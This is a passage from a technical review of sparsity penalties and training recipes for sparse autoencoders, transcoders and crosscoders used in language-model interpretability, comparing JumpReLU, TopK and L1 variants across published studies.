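For a strong latent, the tanh penalty is almost the same as an L0 penalty, since it adds one unit and doesn't push the activation down. For a weak latent, the penalty has a slope that gradient descent can use, more than 600 times as steep at an activation of 0.1 as at 1. Shrinkage is negligible in the one-concept example because, with λ_S = 20, a latent reduces the total loss only if the concept's strength exceeds √20, or about 4.5, where the penalty's slope is practically zero.

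Anthropic let the gradients reach all the parameters, whereas the original recipe's penalty trains only the thresholds. In the published formulas, the encoder receives the full gradient from active latents and none from inactive ones. The tanh penalty can therefore weaken a latent by changing its encoder weights as well as by raising its threshold. This is consistent with Rajamanoharan's comment, which concerned artificial gradients for the encoder, because the tanh penalty gives the encoder a true gradient.

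The third term, the pre-activation loss, penalizes each inactive latent in proportion to how far its pre-activation is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1, the pre-activation is −2 and the decoder vector has length one, the term equals 3λ_P. Minimizing it raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold. The coefficient has to be tiny because a latent active on one token in 10,000 is penalized on the other 9,999. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful against dead latents. TopK's auxiliary loss trains dead latents to predict the remaining error, whereas the pre-activation loss only makes a latent more likely to become active. Training on the reconstruction error then has to make the latent useful.

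Anthropic's printed formula has the activation z_i in place of the pre-activation u_i. Because z_i is zero for an inactive latent, that version would lower thresholds but give the encoder no gradient. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used the recipe and wrote the term with u_i, which also fits the term's name.

Anthropic started training with dense activations, setting the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents were active on each token. It raised λ_S linearly from zero over the entire run.

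Anthropic wrote the recipe for any input X and target Y. Only the encoder's starting weights depend on whether X and Y are the same. If they are, the encoder starts as a scaled transpose of the decoder. Otherwise, it starts with independent random weights. The sparsity rule and its constants are the same in both cases. Anthropic said it had not extensively tested its choices by removing or changing them one at a time, and it published no benchmark of the recipe against the original.

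### A penalty around a target

With either recipe so far, a researcher has to adjust a coefficient and see what L0 results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also described a penalty that takes a target T:

λ(L0/T − 1)²

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this version with a target of 64. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of open dictionaries from Google for its Gemma 3 models, scaled the penalty differently:

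λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

Differentiating with respect to L0 gives

slope = 4λ(L0 − T)/T

With a target of T = 100, the slope is 2λ at an L0 of 150, 0.2λ at 105 and zero at 100. The slope is negative below the target, so training lowers thresholds and activates more latents. A linear L0 penalty has a slope of λ at every L0.

L0 usually settles slightly above the target, because the penalty's slope is zero at the target, where activating another latent would still reduce the error. If one more active latent lowers the error by 0.2λ, L0 settles at 105.

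The coefficient λ can't be copied from one recipe to another. The original target penalty has a slope of 2λ(L0 − T)/T², where T is the target L0. With T = 100, the Gemma Scope 2 version is 200 times as steep for the same λ. McDougall and colleagues state that their scaling roughly matches the linear penalty's slope when L0 is twice the target, but their formula gives a slope of 4λ there, compared with λ for the linear penalty. The two slopes match when L0 is 1.25 times the target.

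The formula as written applies to each token, so it also discourages variation between tokens. With T = 100, two tokens with 50 and 150 active latents average 100, but each has a penalty of 50λ. BatchTopK was designed to allow this variation. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would remove the extra penalty.

### Penalising latents that are active too often

McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty for latents that are active on a large share of tokens. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the straight-through estimator provides a gradient for this penalty too. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google DeepMind project that modified the main sparsity penalty to remove such latents. McDougall and colleagues gave their separate penalty a large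 weight and eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that less frequent latents tended to be slightly easier to interpret.

Higher interpretability scores don't prove that the removed latents were mistakes. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that these latents might describe something the language model represents on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise the scores while making the dictionary less accurate.

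*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, gives evidence for this objection. Most of the frequent latents had a partner that pointed in the opposite direction and was never active on the same token. The individual latents changed between training runs, but together they spanned the same subspace. We would expect this if the model has quantities that are nearly always present and can be positive or negative, because each such quantity needs two latents when activations can't be negative.

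### The recipes side by side

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Anthropic | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ·L0 | λ_S·Σ tanh(4z_i‖d_i‖) | λ(2/T)(L0 − T)² |
| Parameters it trains | thresholds | all | thresholds |
| Further penalty | none | pre-activation loss | frequency penalty |
| Decoder vectors | length one | any length | length one |
| Scale of the data | mean squared length 1 | mean length √n | mean squared length 1 |
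| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Coefficient reaches full value | after 10,000 steps | at the end of training | after 50,000 steps |

In this table, n is the number of input dimensions. The bandwidths differ less than they appear to, because they apply to data on different scales. With 2,500 dimensions, Anthropic's vectors have an average length of 50, so a bandwidth of 2 is 4% of that length. For vectors of length 1, a bandwidth of 0.001 is 0.1% of the length. Anthropic's window is therefore about 40 times as wide relative to the data, rather than 2,000 times.

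The scale of the activations matters for more than the bandwidth. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Zhu et al., 2026) found that differences in activation size between models and layers made autoencoder training very sensitive to its settings. Scaling each set of activations by its standard deviation restored stable training.

### Which recipe is easier to train?

The original recipe can be slow to lower L0. In one researcher's experience, L0 hardly fell during the first billion tokens, and raising λ seemed to have no effect until then. The same researcher never got the recipe to work on a toy model. Anthropic's version did work on that model, and changing its coefficient had much the same effect as in an L1 autoencoder.

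Part of the delay may come from the original settings. Adam changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step on average, and the learning rate for the logarithm of the threshold was 0.00007. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 would increase its logarithm by about 4.6, which would take at least about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step, even if every gradient pointed the same way.

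The original recipe can work on artificial data with different settings. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known directions, used it with an initial threshold and bandwidth of 1.0 and adjusted the L0 coefficient automatically. The resulting autoencoders performed well and had few dead latents. The difficulty on toy models may have come from a bandwidth too small for the data rather than from the L0 penalty.

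Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Anthropic's recipe on a toy model with 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. When they trained autoencoders with different values of λ_S, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range. The slope formula may explain this. If a concept is usually either absent or clearly present, few pre-activations fall between those two cases, so p(θ) is small there and moving the threshold hardly changes L0. Pre-activations in a real language model may not be so clearly separated.

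### Too few latents can produce the wrong directions

Getting L0 right matters because setting it too low changes what the dictionary learns. With BatchTopK on the same toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered the true directions at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other concepts, but at 18 many latents were still correct.

A smaller example from their paper shows why. Suppose concept A appears alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept B on another 40%, always with strength 1, and only one latent may be active. A latent that represents A perfectly misses B whenever the two occur together, so its average squared error is 0.4. Training favours a latent that points along 0.6A + 0.4B, because its squared error is 0.31 when A appears alone and 0.08 when both appear, for an average of about 0.15.

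This weakens the usual way of comparing sparsity rules, which is to measure reconstruction error at the same L0. On the larger toy model with an L0 of 5, a dictionary containing all the true directions would rank below the trained autoencoder, because its error was 4.88 and the autoencoder's was 2.73.

The starting L0 also matters. BatchTopK still found the true directions when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. They did not test Anthropic's dense start in this experiment, but it also lowers L0 gradually, which is the safer direction.

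Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared BatchTopK with Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each autoencoder on a billion tokens. They measured quality by sparse probing, in which a simple classifier answers yes-or-no questions about a text using only a few latents, here 16. Both types did poorly when few latents were active (low L0), and scores peaked at roughly 200 to 250 active latents. Above that range, JumpReLU scored much better than BatchTopK. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds helped, because one shared threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

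The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the two methods also differed in their penalties, their treatment of dead latents and the gradients their thresholds received. It also didn't test Anthropic's exact schedule, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised λ_S over only the first 100 million tokens and left out the final decay of the learning rate. JumpReLU's advantage appeared at L0 values that few researchers use. Most of the open autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100. In that range, the choice between the two rules made little difference to probing, and autoencoders using either rule probably had too few active latents.

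## Did the same rules work when the target became an MLP's output?

Researchers have trained per-layer transcoders with the L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU without changing any of the three formulas. All three methods kept the number of active latents small. The transcoders' performance relative to autoencoders varied between studies, for reasons that are only partly clear.

A transcoder has a harder task than an autoencoder trained on an MLP's output. The autoencoder's input is the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder receives only the MLP's input and must approximate the MLP's whole computation with one layer of latents.

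### ReLU with an L1 penalty

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the activations for both types. The autoencoders reconstructed the MLP's output, which transcoders also predict, so the researchers could substitute either prediction into the running model and measure how much its next-token prediction loss increased. They trained both types with 32 latents per model dimension, 60 million tokens of web text, a learning rate of 0.00002 and the same random seed. Varying λ gave a curve of loss against L0 for each type.

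The transcoders matched or outperformed the autoencoders on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger ones. The researchers chose the learning rate and the values of λ largely by trial and error, and they warned that a wider search might have found that the autoencoders did better.

They also judged 50 transcoder latents and 50 autoencoder latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They used an autoencoder trained on the MLP's input because people judge a latent by the tokens on which it is active, which depends only on the encoder, so both encoders should read from the same place. The two dictionaries had similar L0 values, 44 for the transcoder and 48 for the autoencoder. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents, a difference too small to mean much in samples of 50. Of these interpretable latents, 16 from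 the autoencoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six from the transcoder.

Errors can build up when transcoders replace many MLPs at once. One latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to semicolons in citations. On a test citation, its activation was 12.5 in the original model but only 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. Shrinkage could contribute to this, since an L1 penalty makes each transcoder's output too small. But shrinkage can't explain why a second latent, which responds to "caught" as a participle, became less selective with the transcoders in place. Its activation fell from 20.0 to 16.5 on "He was caught" and rose from 0.8 to 9.0 on "He caught the ball".

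The L1 version is still used outside language models. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies transcoders to models of cell biology, defines the transcoder loss with an L1 penalty.

### The opposite result with JumpReLU

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU transcoders on the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B for *Gemma Scope*, Google's first large release of open dictionaries. They used the linear L0 penalty and nearly the same settings as for their autoencoders. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the language model's loss more than autoencoders on the MLP outputs did, the opposite of the finding on GPT-2 small.

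Lieberum and colleagues offered four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may cope less well with larger or newer models. Gemma 2, for example, has gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together.
- JumpReLU may help autoencoders more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two studies may contain a programming error.
- Other improvements in training may have favoured autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues had used no resampling or other protection against dead latents.

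A third study makes the first reason less convincing. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used TopK and found that plain transcoders also did worse than autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Pythia-160M is small, has no gated MLPs and belongs to a model family on which Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders to be at least as good as autoencoders.

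The two later studies both used a rule without shrinkage and trained on billions of tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion, more than 130 times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues. Either change could have helped autoencoders more than transcoders. An autoencoder's encoder receives the same activations it has to reconstruct, so much of its error probably comes from the limit on active latents and from shrinkage. A transcoder also makes errors that a better sparsity rule doesn't remove, because one layer of latents can't fully reproduce the MLP's function. This would explain why autoencoders gained more from the newer rules, but nobody seems to have tested it by training both types with both rules.

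### TopK and the skip connection

Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoders and plain transcoders with a new type, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

Ŷ = D·TopK(EX + b) + WX + c

The matrix W is the skip connection, which acts on every token and doesn't count towards L0. All three types had the MLP's output as their target and used only the squared error as their loss, without TopK's usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

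To score interpretability, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples. The same model then used the explanation to predict which passages activate the latent (detection) and to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activate it (fuzzing). Each cell below lists results for the autoencoder, the plain transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order. A dash means the researchers reported no plain transcoder.

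| Model | Latents | k | Fuzzing, % | Detection, % | Increase in loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
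| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M, most of the gain in interpretability came from changing the target. Plain transcoders scored 8 to 12 points higher than autoencoders, and the skip connection added another 1 to 4 points. The skip connection mainly improved the loss, cutting the increase caused by plain transcoders by 41% in one configuration and 60% in the other.

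Doubling k should have reduced the plain transcoder's increase in loss, as it did for the other two types, but the increase grew from 1.23% to 1.46%. Training may have gone wrong in that run, so these two rows are weak evidence that TopK transcoders are inherently less accurate than autoencoders.

The interpretability gain could also come from what the encoders read rather than from the target, since the transcoders' encoders read the MLP's input and the autoencoders' read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this mismatch in their blind test and found little difference. Their test was much smaller and relied on a human judge, so the two results may not conflict, but it would have been useful to include an autoencoder trained on the MLP's input in the later comparison.

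Known problems with autoencoders persisted when the target changed. One is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for words starting with L, stays inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead. Paulo and colleagues found absorption about as often in transcoders as in autoencoders, although their measurements were noisy. The distribution of latent activation frequencies was also similar for autoencoders and skip transcoders. In sparse probing, skip transcoders performed about as well as autoencoders, with a small advantage in later layers.

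### What the skip connection takes off the latents

For any fixed set of k active latents, a plain transcoder's output can vary in at most k directions, while an MLP's output can vary in many more. With k = 32 in a model with 768 dimensions, the transcoder must omit most of that variation. W is not limited to k directions, but it must apply the same linear function to every token.

Suppose an MLP's output includes ten linear terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction and writes a multiple of it along another. The component can be positive or negative, so each term needs a pair of latents, one of which is active on nearly every token. The ten terms therefore use ten of the transcoder's 32 active latents on nearly every token, leaving 22 to represent what is specific to the text. A skip connection can represent all ten terms and leave all 32 latents for the rest of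 the MLP's output.

The same addition would ruin an autoencoder. Its target is its input, so setting W to the identity matrix would give perfect reconstruction with no active latents.

L0 doesn't count the skip connection, so a skip transcoder with 32 active latents has more capacity than a plain one with 32. No latent describes what passes through W, and Paulo and colleagues left the study of W to later work. They also didn't run a circuit analysis, but the skip connection should be compatible with it. An earlier latent with decoder vector d can affect a later latent with encoder vector e through the skip connection of a transcoder between them. This contribution is the earlier latent's activation times e·(Wd). The factor e·(Wd) depends only on the weights if the normalisation before each MLP is treated as a constant scaling, as Dunefsky and colleagues had already done for plain transcoders.

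McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU transcoders with and without skip connections for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They covered every layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents and L0 targets of 10 and 100. Skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0, so the benefit is not specific to TopK. The researchers also traced the latents behind a model's prediction on one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". With skip connections, fewer latents accounted for the same share of the total influence on the prediction. They didn't compare either type of transcoder with autoencoders, so it's unclear whether transcoders still have the disadvantage that Lieberum and colleagues found.

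### Starting values

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder suits an autoencoder, because each latent should usually write back the direction it reads. A transcoder initialized this way would produce a rough copy of its input, but its target is the MLP's output. The matrix shapes allow this initialization, but it provides no information about what each latent should write.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore dropped the transposed initialization for transcoders, as Anthropic does in its recipe whenever the input and target differ. McDougall and colleagues describe a transposed initialization and do not mention an exception for transcoders, although they largely followed the methods of the first Gemma Scope.

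For their transcoders, Lieberum and colleagues also stopped subtracting the output bias c from the input before encoding it. Their autoencoders do this because c is close to the average input. In a transcoder, c is close to the average MLP output, so subtracting it from the MLP's input would shift every input by an unrelated vector.

Paulo and colleagues started D and W at zero and c at the mean MLP output. The first prediction is then the mean on every token, which gives an FVU of exactly 1. At that point, the slope of the squared error with respect to the decoder vector of latent i is

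−2 × average of z_i(Y − Ȳ)

Training moves the vector in the opposite direction, towards the activation-weighted average of Y − Ȳ over the tokens on which the latent is active. So a latent that happens to be active on surnames begins by writing whatever the MLP tends to add on surnames. This gives each latent a sensible first direction, as the transposed start does in an autoencoder. The encoder gets no gradient on the first step, because an activation has no effect while its decoder vector is zero.

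Starting the output bias c at the mean keeps latents from learning a constant. Suppose the mean output has a squared length of 4 and the average squared distance from the mean is 6. If c started at zero, the initial error would be 10, and 40% of it would come from the same missing vector on every token. Latents could reduce the error quickly by learning to write that vector, but they would then take up part of the budget on every token until the bias learned the mean. The same argument applies to autoencoders, so the new target doesn't require this change. Lieberum and colleagues and Anthropic both started the output bias at zero and let training find the mean.

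When decoder vectors start at zero, TopK may not keep the latents that write the most. Gao and colleagues avoided this by keeping every decoder vector at length one, so the latents with the largest activations also wrote the most. Vectors that start at zero don't have length one, and unless training later makes their lengths equal, TopK may keep the wrong latent. For example, it may keep one with an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of length 0.1, which writes a vector of length 0.3, and drop one with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 2, which would write a vector of length 2. Training can correct this by rescaling the encoder, but TopK doesn't ensure that it does.

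Without the transposed initialization, training has one less safeguard against dead latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained its JumpReLU transcoders with an added penalty of the same form as Anthropic's pre-activation loss, but with a coefficient ten times as large.

### Two scales instead of one

An autoencoder's input and target are the same vectors, so one constant normalises both. A transcoder's input and target can have very different sizes, but Lieberum and colleagues still divided both by the root mean square length of the input rather than normalising each separately. The normalisation step before each MLP in Gemma 2 gives all input vectors the same length, so this division made every input one unit long. The target kept its size relative to the input, a ratio that can differ from layer to layer. Anthropic's recipe also sets a single scaling constant from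 the inputs.

The effect of λ depends on the size of the target. With a linear L0 penalty and no interference, a JumpReLU threshold settles at √λ, measured in units of the target, so λ = 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.1. In a layer whose MLP output has a typical length of 1, the transcoder ignores contributions smaller than 10% of that length. In a layer with a typical length of 0.2, the same λ removes contributions smaller than 50% of it. Scaling every layer's target to the same typical length would remove this difference, and researchers could absorb the scaling factors into the weights after training.

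An L1 penalty has the same problem, because its shrinkage of λ/2 is also in units of the target. TopK avoids it, because multiplying the target by a constant changes the best decoder and output bias but not which latents the encoder should select. A quadratic penalty around a chosen L0, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, partly avoids it by keeping L0 near that number, but the size of the error still affects how far above the number L0 settles.

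The target also affects a JumpReLU threshold through G, the average increase in squared error when a latent at its threshold switches off. Suppose the latent's activation is θ and the correct contribution to the output is g. Switching the latent off changes the squared error from (g − θ)² to g², so

G = average of (2gθ − θ²)

In an autoencoder without interference, g equals θ and G is θ², as before. In a transcoder, g depends on what the MLP does with an input of that strength. If the MLP doesn't respond to weak inputs, g is zero and G is −θ². Keeping the latent active then adds to the error, so training raises the threshold even when λ is zero. The threshold can therefore learn part of the MLP's nonlinear behaviour as well as enforce sparsity, though the encoder's bias can partly do the same.

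### Which rule suits transcoders best?

No published study seems to have varied only the sparsity rule when training per-layer transcoders on the same model. Dunefsky et al., Lieberum et al. and Paulo et al. each chose one rule and varied the target, so their results compare transcoders with autoencoders.

Comparing results across these studies doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the transcoders trained on the two models that appear in more than one study also differ in other ways. Dunefsky and colleagues trained plain L1 transcoders on Pythia-410M, and Lieberum and colleagues trained plain JumpReLU transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, but Paulo and colleagues reported only TopK transcoders with skip connections for both models. On Pythia-160M, adding a skip connection changed the loss more than switching from autoencoders to plain transcoders did, so it could easily hide the effect of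 the rule. Zhuo and colleagues compared versions of TopK directly, but on cross-layer transcoders, where the rule must also divide the active latents among layers.

The derivation of shrinkage under the L1 penalty holds for any target, which is a theoretical reason to prefer TopK or JumpReLU, but it doesn't help in choosing between those two. JumpReLU's separate thresholds might suit an MLP that responds to different inputs at different strengths, while TopK is less sensitive to the scale of the target. A useful experiment would train both at several matched values of L0, with and without skip connections, alongside autoencoders trained with the same rules.

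Comparing activation functions requires training a separate transcoder with each one, because swapping the function after training breaks the transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested a public set of skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B that had been released without stating their activation function. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU, which is hardly better than always predicting the mean.

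## How should a latent with several decoders be charged?

A per-layer transcoder latent has one decoder vector, so an L1 penalty can weight its activation by that vector's length, as in an autoencoder. A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for every layer or model it covers, and the penalty needs a single weight for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a loss of this form:

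‖x¹ − x̂¹‖² + … + ‖x^L − x̂^L‖² + λ(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m)

Here x¹ to x^L are the activation vectors of the L layers or models, z_i is the activation of latent i, and w_i is its weight. If d_i¹ to d_i^L are the latent's decoder vectors, there are two obvious candidates for w_i:

- summed norm: ‖d_i¹‖ + ‖d_i²‖ + … + ‖d_i^L‖
- concatenated norm: √(‖d_i¹‖² + ‖d_i²‖² + … + ‖d_i^L‖²)

The concatenated norm is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the decoder vectors end to end. An ordinary autoencoder would use this norm if its input were the joined activations. Lindsey and colleagues used the summed norm in all their experiments, though they acknowledge that the concatenated norm might seem the natural choice. The two norms are equal when there is only one decoder vector, so researchers working on autoencoders never had to choose between them.

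| Decoder lengths | Summed norm | Concatenated norm |
|---|---|---|
| nine of length 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 and 0 (exclusive to one model) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 (shared by two models) | 1.4 | 0.99 |

At the same activation, the exclusive and shared latents in the table add vectors with nearly the same total squared length (1 and 0.98), so they can remove about the same amount of squared error. The summed norm penalizes the shared latent 40% more than the exclusive one, while the concatenated norm penalizes it 1% less.

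### Why Lindsey and colleagues chose the summed norm

One reason for using the summed norm was to make a crosscoder's loss comparable with the losses of separate autoencoders. Nine autoencoders on nine layers might each have a latent for the same concept, with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1. The penalties on these latents would add up to 9λ. A crosscoder could merge the nine latents into one without changing the reconstruction. The penalty would still be 9λ with the summed norm, but only 3λ with the concatenated norm, so the crosscoder's loss would be lower even though its reconstruction was no better.

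Merging latents therefore doesn't reduce the penalty under the summed norm. In this example, its only advantage in training is that it frees eight places in the dictionary for other concepts.

The other reason was that the summed norm helps to find latents that belong to one layer or model. When Lindsey and colleagues compared models, they found both shared and model-specific latents with the summed norm, but mostly shared ones with the concatenated norm. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also states that computing one norm over both models does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

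The earlier derivation of shrinkage explains this difference. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length g₁ to one model's activations and g₂ to the other's, and a latent writes vectors of length r₁ and r₂ in the correct directions. With the summed norm, the loss is

(g₁ − r₁)² + (g₂ − r₂)² + λ(r₁ + r₂)

and each length has its own optimum, r = g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2. With the concatenated norm, the last term becomes λ√(r₁² + r₂²), and the optimum multiplies both lengths by the same factor:

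1 − λ / (2√(g₁² + g₂²))

If this factor is negative, both lengths are zero. With λ = 1, g₁ = 5 and g₂ = 0.4, the summed norm gives lengths of 4.5 and 0, while the concatenated norm gives about 4.5 and 0.36. The summed norm can remove one decoder vector and keep the other, whereas the concatenated norm shrinks both by 10%. In this example the summed norm removes a weak but real contribution. Errors of this kind later misled comparisons between models.

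*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with gradients. For decoder lengths of 1 and 0.1, the summed norm has a slope of 1 with respect to each length. The concatenated norm has a slope of about 1 for the longer vector and 0.1 for the shorter one, so it hardly pushes a short decoder vector towards zero.

Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of latents active across the whole model. Each active latent adds one to that number, however many layers it writes to. For a latent with nine decoder vectors of length 1, the concatenated norm gives a weight of 3, which is closer to one than the summed norm's 9. They suggest using the concatenated norm when researchers don't need layer-specific latents or a comparison with autoencoders.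 In cross-layer transcoders, though, its smaller penalty for writing to many layers may favour circuits that skip steps.

### What L0 counts

In a crosscoder, L0 can mean either the number of latents active across the whole model, each counted once, or the number of active pairs of latent and layer, which counts an active latent once for every layer it writes to. Lindsey and colleagues describe the summed-norm penalty as approximating the number of pairs.

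If three concepts persist through nine layers on a token, nine autoencoders would have three active latents each, or 27 in total. An ideal crosscoder would have only three, each active in all nine layers. The two descriptions are equally sparse if we count latent-layer pairs, since both have 27, but the crosscoder is nine times as sparse if we count latents. Dividing the number of pairs by nine gives the average number of active latents per layer, while the number of latents measures how long a description of the whole model would be.

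An exact count of pairs would also need a minimum length for a decoder vector to be counted. In the crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues trained, most latents had their longest decoder vector in one layer and shorter ones in the layers before and after it, often with a gradual decline. The summed norm needs no cut-off because a short decoder vector adds only a small amount to the weight.

The difference between the two counts affects the main experiment in their note. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders, using the same L1 coefficient. They varied training length and dictionary size to find the best size for each amount of compute. A crosscoder uses as much compute per training step as 18 autoencoders that each have as many latents as it does, so the autoencoders have 18 times as many latents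 in total for the same compute.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the autoencoders. The loss included the summed-norm penalty, which merging latents does not reduce, so this result is good evidence that the layers contained redundant structure. But at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

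The crosscoder had a large advantage over the autoencoders when Lindsey and colleagues compared squared error against L0, the number of active latents across the whole model. Part of this advantage comes from how latents are counted, since a concept present in every layer can add 18 to the autoencoders' total but only one to the crosscoder's. The shorter description is still useful to a reader. Researchers could try to get a similar one by grouping autoencoder latents that are active on the same tokens, but Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because autoencoder training is partly random.

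A later comparison looks less favourable to crosscoders. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained BatchTopK crosscoders on eight places in the residual stream of four language models, with 16,384 latents and k = 64. The crosscoders had higher squared error than per-layer autoencoders on all four models, for example 0.64 against 0.53 on GPT-2 small and 3.29 against 1.58 on Gemma 2 2B.

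The autoencoders used the same training settings. If those include k and the dictionary size, eight autoencoders have eight times as many latents in total and 512 active on an average token. The crosscoder has 64 active latents, which can form 512 latent-layer pairs. The two methods then have the same budget of pairs but very different budgets of latents, so the result is compatible with the 18-layer experiment.

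Demou and colleagues also question whether decoder lengths show how widely a latent is shared. They divided the sum of each latent's decoder lengths by the longest one, which gives 8 for a latent that writes equally to all eight layers. The average on Pythia-410M was above 7. They then zeroed the input from one layer at a time, measured how much each latent's activation changed, and computed the same ratio for those changes. The average was only about 2, so a typical latent wrote to nearly every layer but depended mainly on one or two.

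Such a latent is not necessarily faulty. If a concept persists in the residual stream, a crosscoder can detect it in one layer and correctly write it to all eight. But the crosscoders did worse than autoencoders on classification tasks in three of the four models, which suggests that many of their latents were poor. Demou and colleagues improved the crosscoders by linking each latent's weights across layers and, in one version, also hiding random layers from the encoder during training. They kept BatchTopK and k = 64, so the improvement did not come from a new sparsity rule.

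### The weight as a ranking score

BatchTopK has no penalty, but it still has to rank latents, and activations alone can mislead when decoder lengths differ, as they can in a TopK transcoder. Minder and colleagues therefore ranked the latents of their two-model crosscoder by activation times summed norm:

score = z(‖d^base‖ + ‖d^chat‖)

The weight affects only which latents are selected, so the selected latents keep their original activations. After training, a threshold on the same score replaces the ranking. Minder and colleagues also kept TopK's auxiliary loss for dead latents, summing the terms for the two models.

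A higher summed norm increases a latent's L1 penalty, but makes the latent more likely to be kept under BatchTopK. With an activation of 1, the shared latent in the table scores 1.4 and the exclusive one scores 1, so the shared latent ranks higher even though it can remove slightly less squared error.

Ranking latents by the concatenated norm would follow the possible reduction in error more closely, with scores of 0.99 and 1. Minder and colleagues tried this, but it did not find more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. They also tried ranking latents separately for each model, with only that model's decoder norm in the score. More latents then appeared specific to the chat model, but no more truly were. They kept the summed norm, having tested the alternatives only for finding differences between a base model and its chat version.

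Some BatchTopK crosscoders don't use a decoder weight at all. The formula that Demou and colleagues give applies the selection directly to the activations.

Training on several targets raises the same scale problem as training per-layer transcoders, because the same λ has less effect in a layer with larger activations. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by normalising each layer separately. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains one dictionary on several language models, instead divides each model's squared error by its variance. It gives the summed-norm L1 penalty as an alternative but uses BatchTopK, partly because it keeps the number of active latents more stable when activation scales differ.

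### Settings borrowed from autoencoders

The first open replication of the model comparison changed very little. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for autoencoders. They trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
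|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 |
| Training data | 400 million tokens, half web text and half chat |
| Batch size | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| L1 coefficient λ | 2 |
| Initial length of decoder vectors | 0.08 |

Kissane and colleagues' training code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, raises λ linearly from zero over the first 5% of training. They chose the main settings from their experience with autoencoders and did not tune them systematically. The crosscoder had an average L0 of 81 and an FVU of about 0.22 for both models, and it reproduced the division into shared, base-specific and chat-specific latents. The settings therefore produced a usable crosscoder, but they may not be the best ones.

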